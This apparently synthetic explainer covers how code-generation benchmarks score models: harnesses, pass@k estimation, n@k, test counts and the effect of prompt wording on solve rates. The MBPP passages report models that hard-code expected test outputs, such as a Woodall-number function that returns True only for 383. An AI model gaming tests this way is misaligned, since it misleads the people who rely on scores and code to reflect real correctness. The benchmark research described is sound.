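# How the design of code-generation benchmarks shapes model scores

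## What is a code-generation benchmark, and how does it turn programs into a score?

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems, with an automatic way of checking the answers, that researchers use to measure how well an AI model writes programs. For each problem, the model receives a text prompt and writes code in reply. The software around the model, called the harness, runs that code against a test suite, a set of checks that determine whether the program counts as correct. The published score is usually the solve rate, which is the share of problems solved under a stated scoring rule.

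HumanEval, MBPP and APPS all appeared in 2021, and CodeContests and DS-1000 followed soon after. They range from beginners' exercises to programming contests and data science. HumanEval and MBPP became the standard pair for testing new models, but by 2024 they were nearly too easy. *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024) described both as reaching saturation, and its five annotators, all computer science postgraduates, rated 84.8% of HumanEval's problems easy. SWE-bench, a much harder benchmark in which a model repairs real software repositories, still scores by running tests, as the earlier benchmarks do.

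### One problem, from prompt to verdict

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to existing problems are easy to find.

The *HumanEval* documentation page of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, reproduces the first problem. The prompt begins with the header of a Python function, `has_close_elements`, which takes a list of numbers and a threshold. A docstring, the description that Python programmers put at the top of a function, follows the header. It describes the task, which is to check whether any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold, and gives two examples. In one, the list is 1, 2, 3, the threshold is 0.5, and the answer is False.

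The model continues the text from there. Codex would have carried on past the end of the function and written more of them, so Chen and colleagues cut its output at the first new line that began a class, another function, a comment, an `if` or a `print`. What remains is the completion. The harness then joins the prompt, the completion, the tests and one last call into a single program. With a completion made up for illustration, the result looks like this:

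```python
def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:
    """ ...the description and two examples... """
    numbers = sorted(numbers)                  # the completion starts here
    for a, b in zip(numbers, numbers[1:]):
        if b - a < threshold:
            return True
    return False

def check(candidate):                          # the benchmark's tests
    assert candidate([1.0, 2.0, 3.9, ...], 0.3) == True    # list shortened here
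    ...

check(has_close_elements)                      # the final call
```

An `assert` line stops the program with an error if its condition is false. If the program finishes without an error, the verdict is "passed". A wrong answer on any test, a syntax error or a missing import gives "failed", and a program that runs too long gets "timed out". These are the only three verdicts in OpenAI's *human-eval*, the official harness. Running untrusted code is risky, so OpenAI ships the harness with the line that executes programs disabled, next to a warning that users have to read before enabling it.

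Chen and colleagues printed eight Codex samples for another problem, `is_prime`, and three of them passed. Of the five that failed, one was an empty stub with a to-do comment. The other four treat 1 as a prime, although the docstring includes that case as an example. One of the three that passed is also faulty, since it would return True for 0, which the test suite evidently doesn't check. A program that passes may therefore still contain errors that the tests don't detect.

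A correct program can also fail if the tests can't call it. *IndicEval-XL* (2025), a benchmark with prompts in Indian languages, shows a correct prime-checking function in Java, written by the model Llama 7B, that fails every test because the model named it `is_prime_number` and the tests call `isPrime`.

### Why tests replaced text comparison

Until about 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution, the benchmark's own answer. They usually used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. BLEU is a poor measure of whether code is correct. For example, the reference solution for `has_close_elements` compares every pair of numbers in two nested loops. The sorting version above is also correct, but it shares little text with the reference. A copy of the reference with its `<` changed to `>` would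 be wrong, even though its text would match almost perfectly.

Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for Codex's HumanEval samples and plotted the scores of right and wrong programs for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped so much that no cut-off would separate them. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, found something similar on their 10,000 problems. GPT-Neo 2.7B solved 1.12% of the test problems and GPT-2 0.1B solved 0.40%, yet GPT-2 had the higher BLEU on interview-level problems (29.7 against 29.1) and on competition problems (30.2 against 29.3). Those gaps are small, and GPT-Neo was slightly ahead on introductory problems, so BLEU failed to separate the two models but did not consistently favor the weaker one. BLEU also rose as the problems got harder and the models did worse.

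Chen and colleagues also argued that human programmers already judge code by running tests on it. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) had already scored a system this way in *SPoC*, by testing the programs it produced from pseudocode. The system succeeded 25.6% of the time with only its top translation of each problem, and 44.7% of the time with a budget of 100 compilations to search through alternatives. Anyone reporting a test-based score therefore also has to state how many tries the system had.

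### pass@k and how to estimate it

Models usually pick their words partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), so the same prompt can yield a correct program once and a broken one the next time. The standard measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test, averaged over problems. Suppose a single sample passes a given problem with probability p. All k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

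pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

for that problem. Nobody knows p, though, so it takes an estimate. The direct way is to draw exactly k programs per problem and note whether any of them passed. This is right on average but very noisy, because each problem contributes a single yes or no.

Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 programs per problem and counted the number c that passed. Then they asked what share of all possible groups of k programs, taken from those 200, would contain at least one that passed. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. There are C(n,k) groups in all, and C(n−c,k) of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate is

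1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

This estimator is unbiased: over many repetitions of the experiment, its average equals the true pass@k. To see why, note that the number of passing programs equals i with probability C(n,i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i). The expected share of all-failure groups is therefore the sum, over i from 0 to n−k, of

[C(n−i,k) / C(n,k)] · C(n,i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i).

C(n,i) · C(n−i,k) equals C(n,k) · C(n−k,i), since both count the ways to pick i passing programs and k others from n. The C(n,k) cancels, and each term becomes C(n−k,i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i). Factoring (1−p)^k out of the sum leaves the probabilities of each possible number of passes among n−k samples, which add up to 1. The expected share is therefore (1−p)^k, the chance that k fresh samples all fail.

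Estimating p as c/n and putting that into the first formula gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which tends to be too low. If two of five samples passed and k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. The simpler formula gives 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. It is lower because it amounts to drawing samples with replacement, so the second draw can be the same failed program as the first.

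One could object that if p really is 0.4, then the true pass@2 is 0.64 and the shortcut has hit it exactly. In this one outcome it has. But c varies from run to run, and bias concerns the average over all the values it might take. For p = 0.4 and n = 5 they are:

| Samples that passed (c) | Probability of that outcome | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
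| 2 | 0.346 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted average | | 0.640 | 0.592 |

The shortcut underestimates the score by about five points on average. The main problem is that this error shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that draws more samples gets a higher score from the same model. Chen and colleagues found that the gap had not fully closed even with more than five times as many samples as k. With fewer than k samples, no unbiased estimate exists, and OpenAI's script reports no figure.

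Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging across problems. In 2021, the 12-billion-parameter Codex model scored 28.8% at pass@1, 46.8% at pass@10 and 72.3% at pass@100 on HumanEval. If every problem had been equally hard for it, a pass@1 of 28.8% would imply a pass@10 of about 97%. The measured pass@10 is less than half of that because the problems vary greatly in difficulty. On three problems that Chen and colleagues singled out, one sample from Codex passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Drawing more samples adds little to the chance of solving the easiest of these, and even a hundred samples give only about a 39% chance of solving the hardest.

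### n@k, when a system may submit only a few programs

A high pass@100 is of limited use to a programmer who has no tests to run, because someone still has to pick a correct program out of the hundred. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this on Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions. At least one of 100 samples was correct for 77.5% of problems. When they chose the sample with the highest average probability per token, it was correct for 44.5%.

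Programming contests impose a limit of this kind by deducting points for wrong submissions. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, built it into their metric for AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest system. Under n@k, a system samples k programs for each problem and may submit only n of them to the hidden tests, which the model does not see. The problem counts as solved if any of the n passes every test. (This n is unrelated to the n in the estimator above.) The system can choose its submissions by any method that uses only the information a human contestant would have, such as the example inputs and outputs in the problem statement. Li and colleagues mostly reported 10@k.

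If n equals k, the system submits every program, and the problem is solved exactly when at least one of the k passes. This is the definition of pass@k, so pass@k = k@k. For the same k samples, n@k can't exceed pass@k, because submitting fewer programs can't turn a failure into a success.

Chen and colleagues' results on the introductory problems of APPS show how much the scoring rule can change a score. Codex solved 4.1% of the problems with a single sample. When they drew 1,000 samples per problem, kept those that passed the three examples in the problem statement, and submitted one of them, it solved 22.8% (1@1000 in the notation of Li and colleagues). Submitting all 1,000 samples raised this only to 25.0%, so filtering with three examples gave a single submission most of the benefit of 1,000.

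### Partial credit or all tests

The scoring described so far treats a program as either right or wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues reported APPS results using both this kind of measure and one that gives partial credit. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test. The test case average is the fraction of tests passed on each problem, averaged over all problems. A program that passes 20 of a problem's 21 tests scores about 95% on that problem under the test case average and zero under strict accuracy.

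"Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS" includes partial credit because the models of 2021 solved so few problems that strict accuracy might hide real progress, and it predicts that later work will drop the measure. GPT-Neo 2.7B scored 10.15% on the test case average, which gives partial credit, and 1.12% on strict accuracy, which requires passing every test. On competition problems, it scored 6.54% and 0%. Which problems looked harder also depended on the metric, since both GPT-2 models had a higher test case average on interview problems than on introductory ones, but a lower strict accuracy. A program can earn partial credit without solving the problem. For example, when each answer is either YES or NO, a program that always prints YES will pass some of the tests.

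The gap can be wider still for repairs to real software, because most of the tests check behaviour that already worked before the model changed anything. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code once on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its patches passed 80% of the tests on average but resolved only one of the five tasks. One patch passed 20 of 21 tests but failed the only one that checked the behaviour the task asked for. Another passed 644 of 646 but failed the only two that checked the requested behaviour. Five tasks from one repository are not enough to rate an agent, and this one could not run tests on its own work, but the results show that a patch can pass more than 95% of the tests while achieving nothing the task asked for.

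### When tests pass for samples

The same paper reports a subtler error. In pass@k, n is the number of separately generated programs, but Jiang and colleagues describe an implementation that took a single program and set n to its number of unit tests and c to the number of tests passed. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 1 − C(6,5)/C(10,5) = 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, even though both programs are wrong. Used this way, the formula gives the chance that at least one of five tests picked at random from the suite passes, which is high for almost every program.

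The paper measures the effect of this mistake by simulating three agents on ten tasks, with eight independent runs per task. The faulty calculation gave pass@5 scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while counting runs correctly gave 0.125 for one agent and zero for the other two. The data are synthetic, so the size of the gap depends on how the simulation generated them. The abstract attributes the mistake to current agent benchmarks in general, but the paper examines only the code of its own framework, CodeBench, so it is unclear how common the mistake is. OpenAI's harness avoids it by giving each program a single verdict. Its sample run has 200 programs for each of 164 problems, recorded as 32,800 rows with one verdict each.

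### What a single percentage hides

Two correct calculations of "pass@1 on HumanEval" may measure slightly different things. Chen and colleagues gave Codex only the function header and docstring. EvalScope adds an instruction to return only code, extracts the program from any surrounding formatting, and by default stops it after four seconds. Time limits can matter a good deal on harder problems. On the competition problems in APPS, Codex's pass@1000 was 3.2% with a three-second limit and 5.9% when programs that failed only because they were too slow were also counted as correct.

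A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell how the prompt described the problem, which human and programming languages were used, or what kind of programming was tested. The reader also cannot tell how many tests were used to judge each program, or how many correct programs the tests wrongly failed. The temperature, the number of samples and submissions, and whether the problems were already in the model's training data are also missing.

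## What do HumanEval, MBPP, APPS, CodeContests, DS-1000 and their multilingual versions contain?

On HumanEval, a model completes one short Python function. On CodeContests, it writes a whole program that must read input, print the answer and finish within a time limit. On DS-1000, it may only need to add a line or two to an existing script. A solve rate therefore measures a different kind of code generation on each benchmark.

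### HumanEval and MBPP: short exercises

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval to test language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and compared some of its problems to easy software interview questions. The three example problems on which Codex's success rates differed widely show the range. The easiest is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The next is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. In the hardest, the prompt contains a function that scrambles a string by rotating each group of three characters, and the model has to write the function that unscrambles it.

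*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Google's own crowdworkers, who knew basic Python, wrote its 974 problems, each with a short description (usually a single sentence), a function that solves the problem, and three tests. The workers could look things up on the internet, so some solutions may already have existed online, although Austin and colleagues found little overlap with their own model's training data. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58% involved mathematics, 43% lists and 19% strings, with some problems in more than one category.

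One MBPP problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its three tests check that the function returns true for 73 (its reverse is 37, and 2 × 37 − 1 = 73) and false for 70 and 23. The prompt contains the description and all three tests, and the model must return a complete function. The harness then runs the same three tests on that function. A program could pass by hard-coding the three expected answers, though Austin and colleagues saw this only occasionally.

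HumanEval prompts usually include examples, but their number and layout vary. The test suite is separate from the prompt.

### APPS and CodeContests: programming contests

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the 10,000 problems of APPS (the Automated Programming Progress Standard) from websites where programmers practise and compete, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. They spent six months cleaning the collection, removing duplicates and any problem that depends on a picture. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing. The test half has 1,000 introductory problems (such as counting the vowels in a string), 3,000 at the level of a technical job interview, and 1,000 from advanced school and university competitions. Each website rates difficulty on its own scale, so Hendrycks and colleagues mapped those scales onto these three levels.

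APPS problems come in two formats. Some give a function header, and the model has to write a function that returns the answer, much as in HumanEval. The others give only a problem statement, and the model has to write a full program that reads from standard input and prints the answer. In one of these, the input is a string of digits and the program must count the substrings that form even numbers. Chen and colleagues noted that most of the test problems require a full program, but that they had trained Codex mainly on other kinds of code.

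Li and colleagues built CodeContests to train and test AlphaCode. It has 13,328 training problems, 117 validation problems and 165 test problems, and the validation and test problems all come from Codeforces. A typical problem, "Backspace", gives two strings. A person types the first string but may press the backspace key in place of any of its letters, and the program must decide whether this can produce the second string. It must answer YES or NO for up to 100,000 such pairs within two seconds, using at most 256 MB of memory. Models can answer in several programming languages, and AlphaCode wrote half of its programs in Python and half in C++.

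The test problems in CodeContests all appeared after 21 September 2021, later than anything in AlphaCode's training data, so AlphaCode could not have seen them in training. Later models may well have been trained on them, which could inflate their scores.

### DS-1000: gaps in data-science scripts

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) is based on questions from Stack Overflow, a programming website. The researchers kept questions with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer, then selected those that were useful, clear and possible to test. Five of the researchers spent about 1,200 hours in total on the benchmark. The problems cover seven Python libraries, from 291 problems for Pandas, which handles tables of data, to 45 for TensorFlow, which trains neural networks.

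A DS-1000 prompt begins with the user's question, which may include broken code, an error message or an example of the desired output. Next comes a script that loads the library and sets up the data, with a marker where code is missing. The model returns only the missing code. The lines after the marker also give information, such as that the answer has to be in a variable called `result`. The harness runs tests, and for 19.4% of the problems it also checks features of the code itself. For example, if the user asked for a faster method, it can reject a program that gives the right output with a slow loop.

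Of the 1,000 problems in DS-1000, 451 come from separate Stack Overflow questions and 549 are variants of these that Lai and colleagues wrote, partly so that a model could not answer from memory. They changed the wording or layout but not the solution in 152 variants, changed what the code has to do in 235, and made the problem harder in 162. A model that doesn't know a particular library function may fail several problems based on the same question.

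### The multilingual versions

The three main families of multilingual benchmarks all reuse the problems of HumanEval or MBPP. "Multilingual" here refers to programming languages, and the descriptions remain in English.

*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (Athiwaratkun, Gouda et al., 2022) converted HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 12 other languages, including Java, Go, Ruby and Swift. The new versions are called Multilingual HumanEval and MBXP, where X stands for the language. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar et al., 2022) converted the same two benchmarks into 18 languages, including less common ones such as Lua, Racket and Julia. In both projects, programs translated the prompts and tests by fixed rules. HumanEval-X covers only HumanEval. According to *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024), the team behind the code model CodeGeeX made it without this kind of automatic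 conversion. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) lists 820 pairs of problems and solutions in HumanEval-X, which is 164 problems in each of five languages.

The multilingual versions of MBPP change more than the programming language. Athiwaratkun and colleagues rewrote its problems in HumanEval's format, with a function header and a docstring that contains examples. Cassano and colleagues also added a header, but removed the tests from the prompt because they considered hidden tests a much better way to evaluate a model. The prompt for the same MBPP problem can therefore include its tests, examples in a docstring, or no examples, depending on the version.

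### The benchmarks side by side

*Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of models that turn natural language into code, compares 17 benchmarks. The rows below are its entries for the benchmarks described above. Test counts and lengths are averages per problem, and lengths are in characters.

| Benchmark | Problems | Description language | Solution language | Tests | Description length | Solution length | Scenario |
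|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | English | Python | 7.8 | 451 | 181 | Exercises |
| MBPP | 974 | English | Python | 3.1 | 79 | 181 | Exercises |
| APPS | 5,000 | English | Python | 21.0 | 1,743 | 474 | Contests |
| CodeContests | 165 | English | Several | 203.7 | 1,989 | 2,239 | Contests |
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | English | Python | 1.6 | 879 | 137 | Data science |
| MBXP | 974 per language | English | Several | 3.1 | 420 | not given | Multilingual |
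| Multilingual HumanEval | 164 per language | English | Several | 7.8 | 826 | not given | Multilingual |
| HumanEval-X | 164 per language | English | Several | 7.8 | 468 | 265 | Multilingual |
| MultiPL-E, from HumanEval | 164 per language | English | Several | 7.8 | 454 | not given | Multilingual |
| MultiPL-E, from MBPP | 974 per language | English | Several | 3.1 | 181 | not given | Multilingual |

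The solutions in CodeContests are about 12 times as long as those in HumanEval, and its descriptions are more than four times as long. DS-1000 has long descriptions and very short solutions, because much of the prompt is the user's question and the surrounding script. Of the 17 benchmarks in the survey, 11 accept only Python, and only ODEX has descriptions in languages other than English.

"Multilingual" in the last column refers to the languages a benchmark uses, whereas the other entries describe the kind of programming. MBXP and the other multilingual versions still contain exercises.

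In the survey, HumanEval's descriptions are almost six times as long as MBPP's, but the survey seems to have measured different things. Its figure for HumanEval covers about 14 lines, which must include the function header and examples. Its figure for MBPP covers a single line, so it can't include the three tests that Austin and colleagues put in the prompt. Lai and colleagues counted words instead and found a much smaller gap, with 23.0 per problem for HumanEval and 15.7 for MBPP.

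### Why papers give different figures for the same benchmark

Papers report different numbers of tests for HumanEval. Chen and colleagues gave an average of 7.7 per problem, Li and colleagues 7.77, and Zan and colleagues 7.8. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) counted 9.6 in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, their paper on EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. They explained most of the difference in a footnote. The tests for four problems, including one that asks for the sum of two numbers, compare the model's function with the reference solution on random inputs. Liu and colleagues counted each comparison as a test. By their count, these four problems have more than 100 tests each and together hold about a quarter of all the tests in the benchmark.

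Without the random checks, the average is 7.3, which is lower than the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues reported. The random checks therefore explain why one count is so high, but they don't fully explain the differences between the figures. Later papers have copied or rounded whichever number they found. *UniCoder* (2024) gives roughly 9.6 tests, and *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) gives 10.

The expanded version, HumanEval+, has the same problem. Liu and colleagues gave its average as 764.1 tests per problem in one table and 774.8 in the caption of another. The difference is close to the number of original tests, so perhaps only one figure includes them. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the 764 as additional tests, while *CodeChat-Eval* reports an average of 784. A difference of 20 hardly matters with so many tests, but it could mean that the papers used different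 releases.

Reported averages for the number of tests per APPS problem differ because they cover different sets of problems. Lai and colleagues gave 13.2, which is 131,777 tests divided by all 10,000 problems. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 21.2 for the test half alone, and Zan and colleagues gave 21.0. The lower and higher averages can both be right because the training problems have only about five tests each.

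The survey isn't consistent about which problems it counts, either. It lists only the test problems for APPS (5,000) and CodeContests, but all 974 problems for MBPP, although Austin and colleagues tested their models on 500 of them. They used 374 of the others for training, 10 as examples in prompts, and the other 90 for validation.

MBPP also has a cleaned version. Austin and colleagues noticed that some descriptions were ambiguous, such as a request to count the squares in a rectangle, and that some functions took odd arguments, such as a list together with its length. They edited or dropped problems by hand, leaving 426. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model solved 63% with the original text and 79% with the edited text. A score on "MBPP" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version. *UniCoder* used the 500 test problems, while *CodeChat-Eval* used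 a set of 378.

The same confusion affects the multilingual versions. The survey lists 974 problems per language for the MBPP part of MultiPL-E, but Cassano and colleagues wrote of "400+", which fits the cleaned version much better. The HumanEval part of MultiPL-E has fewer than 164 problems in some languages, because five of the Python problems use types with no equivalent in languages such as C++ and Rust, and the translations into those languages omit them.

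Many papers run only part of APPS because testing all 5,000 problems takes a lot of compute. *Magicoder* (2023) used 300 problems in the same proportions as the full test set: 60 introductory, 180 interview and 60 competition. With so few competition problems, solving one more raises a model's competition score by 1.7 percentage points, and none of the nine models compared solved more than two.

Surveys then put such results in one table. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists GPT-4, with a prompting method called CodeChain, at 71.1% on introductory problems, 55.0% on interview problems and 23.3% on competition problems. Weighted by the number of problems at each level in the full test set, these scores average about 52%. The survey gives an overall score of 61.5%, which probably comes from a different selection of problems or a separate experiment.

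### What the averages hide

An average test count is a poor guide to how well the tests cover any particular problem. Liu and colleagues found that HumanEval problems have between 1 and 105 tests, with a median of 7.

The number of tests per problem varies widely in APPS. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that some problems in the test set have only two tests. The figures in their estimate of how often wrong programs pass imply that 890 problems have two tests and 765 have three, together a third of the set. The remaining problems must average about 30 tests each. Li and colleagues warned that a high average doesn't guarantee thorough testing, because some problems may have far fewer tests than the average and some tests may check nearly the same thing.

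CodeContests has an average of 203.7 tests per test problem. Li and colleagues generated 192.7 of these by making small changes to existing inputs, keeping a changed input only if 30 correct solutions produced the same output for it. Of the rest, 1.7 came from the problem statement and 9.4 were hidden tests from the contests. They could not copy more hidden tests because Codeforces does not show the full text of tests longer than about 400 characters.

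Tests also differ in size. An MBPP test calls a function once and compares one result, but a single CodeContests test for "Backspace" can contain thousands of pairs of strings. In DS-1000, the input may be a table or a trained classifier, which takes an expert some time to prepare. Lai and colleagues gave this as the reason DS-1000 has only 1.6 tests per problem on average. The column of test counts therefore doesn't reliably show which benchmark checks answers most strictly.

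DS-1000's problems also differ greatly between libraries. Their descriptions average 140 words overall, but 192 for SciPy and only 21 for Matplotlib, which draws charts. Many Matplotlib questions on Stack Overflow relied on pictures that the models of 2022 couldn't read, so Lai and colleagues rewrote them as text and code in a different format. Each Matplotlib problem has one test and no rule about the form of the code. The best Codex model solved 57.0% of the Matplotlib problems, compared with 26.5% of the Pandas problems in the same prompt format.

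The survey's columns also don't show whether the model sees the tests, whether it has to write a function or a full program, or what time limit applies. They give no dates for the problems, which a reader would need to judge whether a model might have trained on them. The survey predates SWE-bench, so none of its 17 benchmarks involves repairing a real repository.

### Which of them are still in use

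Researchers were still using several of these benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for generating programs, calls HumanEval the de facto standard for measuring how well a model turns descriptions into code. It also says that MBPP problems involve more loops and conditions than HumanEval's, citing Austin and colleagues. However, Austin and colleagues were comparing MBPP with MathQA-Python, a set of mathematical word problems they introduced in the same paper.

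More recent work often uses HumanEval and MBPP problems in experiments on other questions. *CodeChat-Eval* uses them to start conversations in which a model revises its code over several turns, and tests eight models, including GPT-5. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* uses HumanEval+ to measure how instructions about format, persona and urgency affect a model's code. Both use the larger test suites from EvalPlus.

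APPS still appears in the results tables of *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, mostly with older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. DS-1000 is also used for program repair. *Knowledge-Enhanced Program Repair for Data Science Code* (2025) had GPT-3.5 attempt all 1,000 problems and used the 562 incorrect programs as the bugs to fix. It chose DS-1000 because other data-science benchmarks lacked realistic problems and had no tests.

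*DSCodeBench* (2025), intended as a successor to DS-1000, criticizes the older benchmark's prompts as vague, badly formatted and full of irrelevant conversation from the original forum posts, and offers clearer, more structured tasks. Lai and colleagues had presented the prompts' variety as a strength, because real users ask questions this way. They had also rewritten the questions to make them specific enough to test, so the two papers disagree about how well that rewriting worked and about what a data-science benchmark should measure.

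## How much does the wording and layout of a problem change the score?

Solve rates on the same programming task can vary widely depending on how the prompt presents it. A new prompt may leave out information the program needs, or give the same information in a form the model handles less well. Sometimes the model writes correct code but the harness fails to extract it from the reply. This is a measurement error rather than a model error, so interpreting a drop in score requires knowing its cause as well as its size.

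### One task in four layouts

Suppose the task is to find the second largest distinct number in a list of positive integers, and to return -1 if there isn't one. In HumanEval's layout, the model continues a function:

```python
def second_largest(numbers: List[int]) -> int:
    """ Return the second largest distinct number in the list,
    or -1 if there is none.
    >>> second_largest([4, 9, 9, 7])
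    7
    """
```

In MBPP's layout, it reads a sentence and three tests:

```
Write a function to find the second largest distinct number in a list.
Your code should satisfy these tests:
assert second_largest([4, 9, 9, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([5, 5]) == -1
assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
```

CodeContests and many APPS problems ask for a whole program:

```
The first line contains n (1 <= n <= 100000). The second line contains
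n positive integers. Print the second largest distinct number, or -1
if there is none.
```

Input:
4
4 9 9 7
Output:
7
```

A chat user might only write "Write a Python function that returns the second largest number in a list."

The HumanEval version gives the function's name, its input and output types, and an example. The MBPP sentence doesn't mention -1, but the second test shows it, and the tests shown are also the ones used for scoring. The contest version needs no function name because the harness only sends text in and reads text out, but it does give the maximum input size, which warns against slow methods.

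The chat request leaves out most of this. It doesn't specify whether repeated numbers count once, so a model might write a program that sorts the list and takes the second number from the top, which would return 9 for the example above. It also doesn't name the function, so the tests may be unable to call a correct solution.

BigCodeBench, which Zhuo and colleagues released in 2024, contains tasks that use many Python libraries, each in two layouts. The Complete version has a function header and a detailed docstring. The Instruct version turns the docstring into a short request, followed by the lines the code should start with. GPT-4o solved 61.1% of the tasks in the Complete version and 51.1% in the Instruct version. Shortening the docstring also removes details and examples, so the ten-point gap can't be attributed to layout alone.

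### Tests and examples in the prompt

Austin and colleagues varied how many of MBPP's three tests appeared in the prompt. They drew 80 programs per problem from their largest model (137 billion parameters) and counted a problem as solved if any of the 80 passed. The model solved 43.2% of the problems when the prompt gave only the function's name, 55.2% with one test, 59.0% with two, and 58.4% with three.

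The paper concludes that performance doesn't depend much on the number of tests, and says the model solved only three more problems with three tests than with one. But the model scored 55.2% with one test and 58.4% with three, a difference of 16 problems out of 500, so "three" may have been meant as percentage points. The first test raised the score much more, by 12 points. A single `assert` line shows how many arguments the function takes, what they look like and what it should return. Further tests mostly repeat that information, which would explain why they add so little.

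One of the rare hard-coded answers came from a problem where the task was to write a function that recognizes Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on). The expected output is True in only one of the problem's tests, where the input is 383. The model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else.

Austin and colleagues also began each prompt with several solved problems, a method known as few-shot prompting. The choice of examples greatly affected the score. The model solved 59.6% of the problems with the best set of examples and far fewer with many other sets. With one of those other sets, it solved 19 problems that it had missed with the best set. In total, it solved 66.4% of the problems with at least one set. Failed programs often referred to a data structure from one of the examples. Some sets led the model to write long, repetitive answers that ran past the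 length limit.

The cleaned version of MBPP raised smaller models' scores about as much as the largest model's. On the same 100 problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 35% to 45% and the 68-billion-parameter model from 48% to 61%. However, the cleaning changed the tests of 30 problems as well as the text of 56. The largest model solved 16 problems it had previously failed, but about two of those had not been edited, so chance played some part. Austin and colleagues looked at 15 problems where the outcome changed after edits to the text alone. In 11 of them, the edit added detail, such as saying that the function should flatten a nested list before summing it.

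### Missing, vague and contradictory descriptions

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, measured how the solve rate changes as a problem's description becomes more detailed. They used HumanEval and two 60-problem parts of ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programs in C++. One part has serial code, and the other uses OpenMP, which splits work between processor cores. For each problem, GPT-4.1 wrote a very detailed description based on the original prompt and the reference solution. The researchers then shortened this description by having a model summarize it in 10 to 200 words, or by removing paragraphs or runs of sentences. Each problem had 41 prompts, from the function header alone to the full description.

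These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from Alibaba:

| Description in the prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the header | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Original benchmark text | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| 200-word summary | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full detailed description | 86.0% | 96.7% |

On HumanEval, the model scored 79.9% with a 50-word summary and 86.0% with a 100-word summary, about the same as with the original text. More detail helped little after that. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may confuse the model, although the fall from 92.1% to 86.0% is only ten problems. The model scored 28.0% with the header alone, so a name and a set of types can reveal a lot, unless it remembered some of these well-known problems from training.

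The 30-point gain on OpenMP is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 was given the reference solutions, and the researchers rewrote or regenerated 19 of the 60 detailed prompts until this same Qwen model could solve the problems reliably. The high score with the full description is therefore partly a result of how the prompts were made. Zi and colleagues also found that step-by-step instructions were among the most helpful additions, but such instructions complete part of the task that the benchmark is meant to test. The result shows that the model can write the parallel code once the prompt explains how, but not that the original prompts left out necessary requirements.

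In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite the HumanEval and MBPP problem descriptions to be incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and kept the tests the same. One MBPP problem is to find the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version leaves out "triangular", and the ambiguous version describes the prism as a three-sided form stretched across a distance. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten descriptions and judged that 85% were natural and 93% had the intended flaw, then corrected the others by hand.

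| Model and benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 50.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 14.7% |

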